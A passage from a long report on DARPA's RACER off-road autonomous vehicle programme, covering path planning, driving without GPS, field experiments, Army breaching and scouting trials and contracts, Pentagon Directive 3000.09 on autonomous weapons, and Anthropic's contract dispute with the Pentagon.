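The average steering angle is 0.73 × (−10) + 0.27 × 0 + 0.005 × 10, or about −7.2 degrees. The vehicle turns left a little less sharply than in the candidate with the largest weight, and the right turn has almost no effect because its weight is so small.

The smaller λ is, the more strongly the lowest-cost path dominates. With λ = 0.5, the same costs give an angle of −9.8 degrees, so the vehicle practically follows the best candidate. With λ = 20, they give −1.6 degrees, because even the bad right turn has a weight of about a quarter. Triest and colleagues used λ = 20, but the effect of that value depends on the scale of the costs, and a team whose costs run into the thousands may need a large λ.

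Averaging possible paths can steer the vehicle into an obstacle. If a tree stands straight ahead and the program rates swerving left and swerving right equally, the average of the two is to hit the tree. The program makes most of its variations close to the previous plan, so once that plan leans to one side, most candidates pass the tree on that side. The high penalty for hitting the tree also removes nearly all the influence of paths that go straight. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, which is one reason to replan 30 times a second.

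The planner must also keep the vehicle upright. Han and colleagues rejected paths on which the sideways push from turning and the slope of the ground exceeded a limit. On level ground the push is v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the radius of the turn. They raised the limit in tests until the safety driver found the driving too risky, and settled on 3.4 metres per second squared. At 7 metres per second (16 mph), the tightest turn allowed on level ground has a radius of about 14 metres. If the ground falls away by 10 degrees towards the outside of the turn, gravity adds to the push and the minimum radius grows to about 30 metres.

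A similar calculation limited how hard the vehicle landed in ditches. On a three-kilometre course full of ditches, it cut the driving time from 11 minutes 22 seconds to 8 minutes 54 seconds, because the older method slowed down for every ditch, however shallow. But on a hilly two-kilometre course driven in reverse, the new method was slightly slower and needed an intervention when the vehicle began to stall at a crest where the planner had predicted it would leave the ground.

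For the 2025 test of the RACER Heavy Platform, Schmittle and colleagues instead used a planner that searches the map for a route and stops at the map's edge.

### Steering, throttle and wheels that slip

In Washington's system, the control software compared the actual speed with the planned speed and corrected the difference, adding throttle for slopes and drag. Because commands take a moment to act, the planner started each new plan from where the vehicle would be once earlier commands had taken effect.

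A command that turns a vehicle neatly on a dry trail may make it slide on wet grass, so the planner's predictions can be wrong even if its map is right. *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Gibson, Alavilli and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that JPL trained to anticipate this. The software looked up the appearance of the ground under each wheel along a possible path and used it to correct a standard physical model of the vehicle. The researchers checked it against hundreds of kilometres of hard driving they had recorded during RACER.

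### Driving without GPS

DARPA says RACER's autonomy stack works "independent of GPS or pre-mapped routes". In the same announcement, Stuart Young, the programme manager, makes the weaker claim of "decreasing reliance on GPS". The teams' work supports the stronger claim for avoiding obstacles, but only the weaker one for reaching a distant destination.

A vehicle can avoid a tree using only the tree's position relative to itself. JPL's software calculated this position by matching successive lidar scans and measuring the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, a technique called odometry. Frey and colleagues designed X-Racer to use odometry to reach its goals without GPS.

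Small errors in odometry add up. If they amount to 1% of the distance travelled, a vehicle's estimate of its position is off by 120 metres after 12 kilometres. This hardly affects steering, because the local map moves with the vehicle, but it matters a great deal if someone intends to fire at coordinates the vehicle reports. Slippery ground makes the errors worse. TerrainNet's run in deep snow covered 1.1 kilometres and needed two interventions, mainly because the wheels slipped and the software lost track of how the vehicle had moved.

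Some of the tests also used GPS. Schmittle and colleagues assumed that the vehicle had GPS to navigate to the waypoint. On the snow run, the researchers had marked a nearby fence in advance by GPS so that the vehicle would keep away from it. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes satellite positioning as "one input among many" for programs like RACER. That description fits these tests better than the article's headline does. DARPA's closing announcement gives no distance or position error for a run without GPS, so it doesn't show how far a vehicle can go before it needs a position fix from another source.

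### Eight experiments

DARPA ran eight experiments, the first in spring 2022 and the last in late 2025, both in the desert at Fort Irwin, California. The table shows what DARPA reported about the first four.

| Experiment | Place and date | Terrain and results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fort Irwin, March to April 2022 | Desert with rocks, bushes and ditches; more than 40 runs of about 2 miles; just under 20 mph |
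| 2 | Camp Roberts, California, September 2022 | Larger and steeper hills, slippery surfaces and ditches |
| 3 | Fort Irwin, March 2023 | More than 55 runs; 246 miles in 24.6 hours; speeds of about 25 mph |
| 4 | Texas, late 2023 | Vegetation, rocks and creek crossings; more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles; over 150 miles; up to 30 mph |

The main difficulty in the first experiment was recognising obstacles at higher speeds, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). DARPA chose hills for the second experiment so that the teams would also have to control their vehicles on steep descents and plan farther ahead.

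Reported speeds rose by about half between the first experiment and the fourth, but these are the higher speeds that the vehicles reached, not their averages. *DARPA Holds 3rd Experiment for RACER Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle Demonstration Program* (Edwards, 2023) reports 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph, compared with the 25 mph given in the same report. An average of 10 mph is still useful for a scout, but if a commander planned on 25 mph, the robots would arrive hours late on a long route. Young also said that people had needed to interact less with the vehicles, but Edwards gives no figure for this.

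The fourth experiment was the hardest. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes buggies driving with nobody on board through 15 square miles of Texas training land. Neither team had driven there before or received sensor data from the area, and DARPA allowed no practice before the official runs. DARPA reported equivalent results at night. Driving on unfamiliar land is much better evidence of general ability than a fast lap on a familiar course, though the announcement doesn't include how often people intervened.

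The Heavy Platform first appeared at the same experiment. It drove more than 30 miles on set routes, mostly to test its controls and collect data. By 2025, Schmittle and colleagues had a Heavy Platform choosing its own way between the trees.

DARPA planned two more experiments for 2024 and continued the series through the eighth experiment, which it says proved the perception software. Its closing announcement gives no speed, distance or intervention count to support this. The other events it describes from that autumn were mine-clearing and scouting trials with Army units.

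### From weeks of retraining to a day

Earlier systems needed weeks of retraining for a new environment. In RACER's closing announcement, Young says this now takes a day. That could matter more to an army than another 5 mph, because armies seldom choose where they fight, and software trained in a Californian desert will have to work in wet woodland in Europe.

Retraining in a day is plausible. It means collecting data, labelling it, training the network and checking the result, and labelling by hand is often the slowest part. JPL's hindsight method removes most of the hand labelling. For the first RoadRunner, the software automatically produced more than 10,000 labelled examples from less than an hour of driving over 8.6 kilometres. Washington's snow test also needed little hand labelling. Meng and colleagues adapted TerrainNet, which had not been trained on snow, with 15 hand-labelled lidar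 scans, compared with 6,000 for the original.

But a vehicle may still drive worse than it did at home after its network has been retrained in a day. After its adaptation to snow, TerrainNet still needed two interventions in 1.1 kilometres. Frey and colleagues had tested RoadRunner only on similar land nearby and didn't expect it to cope with entirely new environments. The later version did better when Patel and colleagues tried it, without retraining, on recordings from a desert, a beach, a canyon and a dense forest. They concluded that it "starts to generalize". This is more cautious than anything in DARPA's announcement, and it describes predictions of terrain, which are easier to get right than a complete drive.

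A convincing test of the one-day claim would compare interventions per mile for the same vehicle on the same unfamiliar course with the old network, one retrained for a day and one retrained for weeks. DARPA's announcement contains no such comparison. Inside GNSS reports that the last experiment demonstrated the rapid retraining, but DARPA says only that the experiment proved the perception software.

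Retraining overnight is also too slow for a vehicle that drives from a dry track onto mud. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method for adjusting predictions of the vehicle's movement during the drive. This helps with changes in grip, but it wouldn't enable the software to recognise a kind of obstacle it had not been trained on.

The universities and JPL published their RACER methods in detail, including error rates and failures, but mostly tested them on recordings or on a few runs of one to three kilometres. DARPA tested whole systems over hundreds of miles but announced only totals and top speeds. None of them reported how far a vehicle can drive through unfamiliar country, at a useful average speed, before someone has to rescue it, which is what a user would most want to know.

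Outside researchers still considered the problem unsolved after RACER had ended. In March 2026 Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues wrote in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* that autonomous vehicles were "currently unable to safely operate off-road at high-speed". They argued that existing planners either ignored some of the ways rough ground can roll a vehicle over or took too long to compute. Their own planner, which they tried on a full-size vehicle, lets the wheels leave the ground as long as the vehicle won't tip over. This doesn't contradict DARPA's 30 mph in Texas, since a vehicle can reach that speed on easier stretches and slow down for the rest, as a scouting robot could when it isn't under fire.

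## From DARPA experiments to Army units and contracts, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025 soldiers used RACER vehicles to open a lane through a minefield and to scout an opponent. DARPA was about to end the RACER programme, and the Army was deciding which ground robots to pay for. Over the next year the Army chose companies to build robots for clearing obstacles and carrying supplies, but none to build a robot that finds and attacks an enemy.

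### Clearing mines at Fort Hood, October 2025

At Fort Hood, Texas, the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the RACER Heavy Platform, DARPA's 12-ton tracked vehicle, to bring a line charge to the edge of a minefield. A line charge is a long string of explosives that a rocket pulls across the minefield. The blast sets off the mines beneath it or throws them aside, which opens a lane for an attacking force. Soldiers call this breaching, and they usually have to do it while the defenders shoot at them.

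A general from III Armored Corps, the brigade's parent formation, had invited DARPA at the end of 2024 to take part, according to Roaten's *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*. The MICLIC is the Army's line charge, which travels on a trailer. The Heavy Platform had never towed a trailer, so the team had to adjust its driving software to keep it from tipping the trailer or itself over. Soldiers started rehearsing on 1 October 2025. Contractors taught Cpl. Lameka Bird the basics of the controls in about an hour, and Bird compared operating the vehicle to "a video game".

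In a live-fire exercise that month, the vehicle drove across rough ground to the charge's firing point, as Davis (2025) describes in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*. The main demonstration followed on 30 October. Soldiers chose where the vehicle should go and could steer it with an Xbox-style controller. Davis, writing for III Armored Corps, calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate than DARPA's "autonomous" because people sometimes drove it. Neither Davis nor DARPA explains how the soldiers fired the charge. The task required no target recognition because the engineers already knew where the minefield was.

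The trial showed that a robot could deliver a heavy charge and that soldiers could quickly learn to direct it, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot would do the job well in combat. DARPA and the Army did not publish driving times, how often soldiers took over, or how many mines were left in the lane. The obvious comparison would be to run the M1150, the crewed armoured breaching vehicle that Bird was already certified to drive, on the same course.

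The brigade kept training with the robots. In March 2026, *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026) described soldiers using a RACER vehicle alongside Overland AI's ULTRA, which laid smoke as it drove towards an objective. Spc. James Chubb, a combat engineer who operated both, put an engineer's chance of surviving a breach at about 8%. Chubb gave no source for the number, but the danger explains why engineers want to do this work from an armoured vehicle some distance away. The brigade's commander, Col. Justin Pritchard, was more worried about supporting the robots than about the robots themselves. The brigade still had to connect them to its planning systems and work out how to repair them, or replace them when the enemy destroyed them.

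### Scouting at Fort Irwin, November 2025

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy for Army units that train at Fort Irwin. In November 2025 its reconnaissance squadron fitted RACER's smaller vehicles, the Polaris buggies, with surveillance sensors and sent them on long-range scouting missions during an exercise against another force. Soldiers assigned the missions, and the buggies drove themselves. DARPA says the regiment had never had this capability.

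This was closer to the Fort Knox task than the minefield was, and in one way it was harder than a range with mock targets, because the opponents were soldiers who could move and hide. But DARPA doesn't say whether software recognised the opponents or soldiers spotted them in the sensor images. Nor does it say how far the buggies drove, how many units were found or how many buggies were lost. Stuart Young's figure of 12 to 15 kilometres was for human scouts, and DARPA doesn't claim the buggies went that far. Sgt. 1st Class Gavin Ros said the system was "working very well for what we need it to", which is encouraging but hard to judge without knowing what the squadron needed.

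The developers also had years of data from the desert where the buggies drove, because DARPA had held RACER's first and third experiments at Fort Irwin. Testing in a wood in Kentucky or Poland would have shown more about how well the software works in a new place.

### Did the vehicles need GPS?

DARPA describes RACER's software as independent of GPS. Connery's account seems to contradict this, since the soldiers at Fort Hood directed the vehicles mainly by giving them a GPS location. Chubb said, "you give it a point on the GPS, and it does the rest".

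The two accounts are compatible because a GPS location is a pair of coordinates, which a soldier could also read off a paper map, and a vehicle can drive towards them by odometry without receiving a satellite signal. DARPA also says the vehicles don't need a route mapped in advance, which fits Chubb's description, because the soldiers supplied a destination and the software found the way.

But the Fort Hood training doesn't support DARPA's claim either, because nobody reported switching GPS off. Without GPS, a breaching vehicle with an odometry error of 1% would be 20 metres off after two kilometres. A line charge fired from there could open a lane well to one side of where the tank crews behind expect it, unless an operator noticed the mistake on camera.

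The accounts disagree more seriously about human help. DARPA says that in the autumn trials its vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention", and it headed its account of the Fort Irwin exercise "No Babysitter Needed". Chubb said that soldiers took over by remote control when the ground became too narrow or difficult. These statements could both be true if they describe different drives. But a commander would be wiser to plan for remote takeovers, because they require a working radio link and an operator who isn't busy with another vehicle.

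### The end of RACER and the companies that came out of it

On 14 January 2026 DARPA announced that RACER was ending. It did not name an Army programme that would adopt the software. Young instead made a pitch to private equity firms, and DARPA suggested farming, construction and mining as markets. It named two companies that had grown out of the work: Field AI, from research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Overland AI, from the University of Washington.

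Overland AI took years to get from laboratory research to an Army contract. Army researchers met its co-founder, Byron Boots, at a 2018 conference where Boots was showing machine-learning work on small radio-controlled cars, according to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026). Boots co-founded the company in 2022, and in 2023 described the RACER team's system as a prototype at level 5 to 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical readiness, where 9 means equipment proven in actual use.

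Overland AI later won a place in most of the Army's ground-robot efforts. The Army did not choose Field AI for any of the contracts described below. DARPA took four of the programme's vehicles to Fort Knox nine months after announcing the programme's end.

### The robot the Army decided not to buy

The Army had already spent years on a robot for much the same role as the Fort Knox vehicles. Its Robotic Combat Vehicle was to scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles, deter ambushes and guard their flanks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). Operators in other vehicles would control it, and the Army hoped that better software would eventually let one person control several robots. Four companies received a total of about $24.7 million to build early prototypes, according to the U.S. Army's *Army selects four companies for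 Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*.

In May 2025 a general told staff that the Army expected to halt work on the Robotic Combat Vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. The Army had been about to give the next contract to Textron, which also makes the chassis for the RACER Heavy Platform. By August it was asking companies for a cheaper robot costing no more than $650,000.

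Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who runs the Army's new buying office for autonomous systems, later gave cost and survivability as the reasons. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* (2026), he points to small explosive drones, which have made it much harder for an expensive ground vehicle to survive. The Army now wanted many cheap robots it could afford to lose. That is a sensible response to drones, but it leaves less money per vehicle for the sensors and computers a robot needs to recognise a hidden enemy.

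### What the Army paid for instead

On 27 August 2025 the Army gave three companies a total of about $15.5 million to make an existing light truck, the Infantry Squad Vehicle, drive itself off-road. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) names them as Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI (UxS means unmanned systems). Forterra, a Maryland company, also supplies the self-driving software for a Marine Corps vehicle called ROGUE Fires. Scout AI, from California, was to install its own software, Fury. The company said the Army might buy up to $150 million worth of equipment after the 16-month contract, according to ASDNews' *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025). That maximum is about ten times the total awarded to all three companies.

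Within a month, the Army dropped the requirement to use its own truck and told the companies to bring whatever vehicles they preferred. The Army cited changing technology, but an industry official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs* blamed shortcomings in the truck, possible safety risks and the small size of the contracts.

By August 2026 the Army had changed its mind again and settled on a single vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, a light military buggy. Polaris supplied twelve. A year after the first awards, the Army was still finding out which company's software drove best, and putting all of it on the same model allowed a direct comparison, much as DARPA had done by giving its RACER teams identical buggies. Michael Rose, the buying office's technology chief, described the aim as "continuing what the RACER program started" in Breaking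 Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026).

Other selections were for particular jobs.

| Announced | Job | Companies | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Off-road driving | Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI | Comparison on Polaris MRZRs |
| July 2026 | Breaching minefields and other obstacles | Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA, Overland AI | Trial with an Army unit due in early 2027 |
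| August 2026 | Supplying front-line infantry, evacuating casualties, extending radio networks | American Rheinmetall, Forterra, HDT, Hendrick's Motorsports, Maren-Go, Overland AI | Trial with an Army unit due in early 2027 |

In 2026 the Army announced the companies it had selected, with contracts to follow. John (2026), in *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*, expected the breaching contracts within weeks. The trials in early 2027 are meant to help the Army decide whether to start production. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) describes the same path for the supply robots, so neither selection was an order for a fleet. For both jobs the Army wants robots that work beyond the operator's line of sight, where hills and trees can also block the radio link.

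Overland AI also won a smaller contract, worth $2 million, to supply vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division. The contract followed a competition in which soldiers designed and ran the missions, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*. Overland AI said afterwards that the competition had exposed "brittle technology". As the winner, the company had an interest in saying so, but missions run by soldiers are a better test than a company's own demonstrations.

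The Marine Corps was further along in one respect, having signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles in June 2026. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reports that the contract was worth nearly $20 million and that the vehicles are for air-defence units.

### Project Sandhills 2.0, August 2026

Army engineers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, had been working on robots for clearing obstacles since late 2022 under the name Project Sandhills. The first round produced a small robot based on a Polaris utility vehicle, which the United States sent to Ukraine. A senior soldier told Roaten that the robot had no defence against drones and that the engineers had concluded its successor needed one (*US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*).

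For the second round, the engineers used four Ford F-250 pickup trucks with Forterra's self-driving software. Two carried a turret called Edda, which detects small drones by sound and sight and shoots them with a shotgun. The engineers also had a container of small drones, a program that searched aerial pictures for mines, and a line charge filled with explosive slurry. Soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent the trucks along them to the obstacle. The engineers wanted to test all this equipment on one problem because a cheap drone could destroy a truck before it placed the line charge.

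Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes part of the trials, where its reporter saw the turret hit two targets flying overhead. The reporter also saw a truck manoeuvre a line charge into position and the charge explode, so the main pieces worked at least once. Allums, writing for the Army, says that the trucks cleared obstacles and that the turret shot down drones within seconds. Neither account gives the number of attempts, how many drones got through or how often a soldier had to rescue a truck. Without those figures, nobody can say how often the whole sequence would work under attack.

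The choice of an ordinary pickup was deliberate. Phil Cotter of Forterra argued that the Army could get large numbers of robots more easily if they shared parts and maintenance with a mass-produced truck. The alternative is a crewed breaching vehicle that costs millions. A pickup offers almost no protection and can't cross ground as difficult as a tracked vehicle can, so the argument depends on the Army having enough trucks to lose several in each breach.

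The turret came closest to a robot that finds and attacks targets. Its sensors detected and tracked the drone, but Allums describes the gun as "human-authorized", meaning that a person had to permit its use. The turret's maker, 9 Mothers, says it can hit drones at 10 to 100 metres. A drone flying straight at it at 30 metres per second (67 mph) would cross that range in three seconds, so a person could approve each shot only by watching constantly. Soldiers might therefore prefer to authorise the turret in advance for a set period or area. Allums doesn't say which arrangement the engineers used. Deciding to shoot at a small drone is also much easier than deciding to shoot at a ground vehicle, because nobody is aboard the drone.

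### Was the Army buying robots to find and attack targets?

In December 2025 Alex Miller, the Army's technology chief, listed breaching, reconnaissance, strike and "fires" (the military word for artillery and missiles) as the missions the Army planned to automate, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). The same month the Army opened a $2 million prize competition with its command in Europe. *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions* (Kent, 2025) lists the eligible entries, which include systems that detect, identify, track and "neutralize" threats, and robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The finals were due in Germany in March 2026.

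Gibbs's office, which opened in February 2026, has a team for target identification, automatic requests for artillery fire and "hunter-killer" operations. The last term probably refers mainly to aircraft, not to ground robots like those tested at Fort Knox. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) puts the abbreviation "UAS-LM" in front of it, which probably means drones and loitering munitions (explosive drones that circle until they have a target). A different team covers ground reconnaissance and breaching.

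The Army was also planning a self-driving missile launcher, and Miller expected several companies to show prototypes around July 2026. It would drive and fire, but it could get its targets from people or sensors many kilometres away. And the Army had ground robots that could carry guns. One of these can mount a heavy machine gun or an anti-tank missile, but the U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* still describes it as experimental and outside any funded programme.

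On 1 October 2026, two weeks before the Fort Knox test, the acting Army secretary ordered the Army to create a command for autonomous systems. Its priorities include combat vehicles, fires, reconnaissance and target acquisition, and equipment is to reach units by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027 (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*).

Finding and attacking targets was therefore one of the Army's goals by autumn 2026, but the companies it had picked to build ground robots were working on clearing obstacles, carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. Those jobs suited the Army's existing technology. A robot that carries ammunition or a line charge goes to a place that soldiers have already chosen, so it mainly needs good driving software, and if that software fails, the Army may lose a truck. A robot that looks for enemies also needs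 reliable target recognition, and the Army had published far less evidence of that.

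## The rules on human control of weapons, 2012 to 2026

The Army wanted robots that could find and attack targets, and Pentagon policy did not forbid them. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets. The Fort Knox arrangement, in which an operator had to approve any attack, falls in a category exempt from that requirement.

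### Two versions of one directive

Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* was partly meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. Its central definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted soon afterwards, was that an autonomous weapon could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

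The Pentagon replaced that text in January 2023. The new version was 24 pages long, up from 15 (Breaking Defense, 2023), and added ethical principles for AI, a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. It imposed no major new limits. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

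The definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the word "human" before "operator". The change doesn't let a program take the operator's place, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

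### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself once activated. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can watch it and stop it, but still classes it as autonomous.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software can search for, identify and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the missile. The operator has to keep control only of which targets are selected.

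The directive also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The weapon can then attack the tanks in that formation without further approval and still count as semi-autonomous. A type of tank is not a specific target group, so a weapon ordered to attack any tank of a given model counts as autonomous.

That distinction can become unclear during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for them one by one, they may find tanks that were never part of the formation. The directive doesn't make clear whether the commander's original selection still counts.

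The classification also depends on how people intend to use a weapon. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if soldiers use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in its sensor's view. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision. That procedure makes the drones semi-autonomous in use.

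### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision. Pentagon policy did not use that phrase then, and the 2023 text doesn't use it either. Press reports sometimes describe the directive as requiring human oversight of lethal decisions, which is only loosely true.

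The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. A commander might exercise it hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the time limit and the types of target and checking that civilians are unlikely to be there. After that, nobody would have to look at the individual targets. DARPA's statement that the Fort Knox system complied with the directive therefore wouldn't by itself show that a person approved the attack.

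The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. There is a good argument for this flexibility. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles may have seconds to respond, and could be sunk if a person had to approve every shot. A robot searching farmland usually has more time, and more people nearby who are not enemies. But a flexible standard is hard to enforce. Two officials could approve opposite arrangements for the same robot and both claim to have followed the directive.

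A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the machine will perform, which the operator has to perform, and how to switch functions on and off.

### Three weapons under the directive

The table applies the 2023 definitions to three simple cases.

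| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A robot finds vehicles, and an operator approves each target before it fires | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, if the weapon has no mode intended for selecting targets itself |
| A robot attacks any vehicle of a listed type in a set area | Autonomous | Needed before formal development and again before fielding |
| A gun shoots down drones approaching a base while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed, if it only defends against sudden or overwhelming attacks and targets equipment |

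The first case resembles the Fort Knox test. A software change could turn it into the second without visibly changing the vehicle. The directive partly covers this possibility by requiring senior review of a weapon that has both kinds of mode, even if its users normally choose the semi-autonomous one.

In the second case, the robot would still need review even if an operator had a stop button, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence and this robot hunts for targets.

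The 2023 revision added a variant of the third case, exempting supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. An anti-drone turret on a driverless truck, like the one at Fort Bragg in August 2026, could select and shoot at drones without senior review once the Army deployed it, provided an operator could intervene. The exemption covers only "materiel", which means equipment, so the same turret would need review if its users also wanted it to select people as targets. The directive doesn't specify how this limit applies to a vehicle with people inside.

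A fourth exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Under this exemption, a robot could choose which enemy radios to jam, while a person still decided on every explosive attack.

### The senior review and how to avoid it

A weapon that needs review must pass it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

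The first review mainly covers the design and test plans. Officials check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second review, developers must have demonstrated much of this in realistic conditions, trained the operators and completed the legal review.

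Early research largely falls outside the review process because of when the reviews are due. For most projects, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review and work to reduce the main technical risks. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, and the directive separates it from "testing, exercises, or experiments". A research agency could therefore run a range test of a robot that selects its own targets before the review for formal development or the one for fielding was due. The agency would still have to follow the directive's other rules, including those on design and safety.

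The deputy defense secretary can waive both senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate sections on testing and legal review, so those duties still apply on paper. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the review process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the Pentagon was carrying out the new reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon still "largely unforthcoming". Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hadn't. The public therefore doesn't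 know how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped the review.

### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

The testing requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so they would apply to a robot like those at Fort Knox if the Army fielded it as a weapon. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and poor interaction between people and machines among the possible causes of failure.

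The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing missions, not as "never engaging targets". Somebody therefore has to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable, and the answer will differ between an empty desert and a town.

Software updates complicate testing further. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI systems with new data, and DARPA claims that RACER's software needs only a day of retraining for new terrain. But changes made after a weapon's first operational tests need appropriate tests of their own, to make sure that safety features still work. An autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Showing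 that a retrained robot is safe to arm may therefore take much longer than retraining it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence contracts.

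Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful military uses to allow. Anthropic wanted stricter limits on weapons than the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review. Limits in a contract would also have been harder to change, because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive by itself but would have needed Anthropic's agreement to rewrite the contract.

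In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, two days before the Fort Knox test, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

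The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They don't settle how much control a person must have over a weapon.

### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, before either ruling, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year.

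The memorandum also responded to the Anthropic dispute by ordering agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they may grant waivers. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, called the memorandum a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails.

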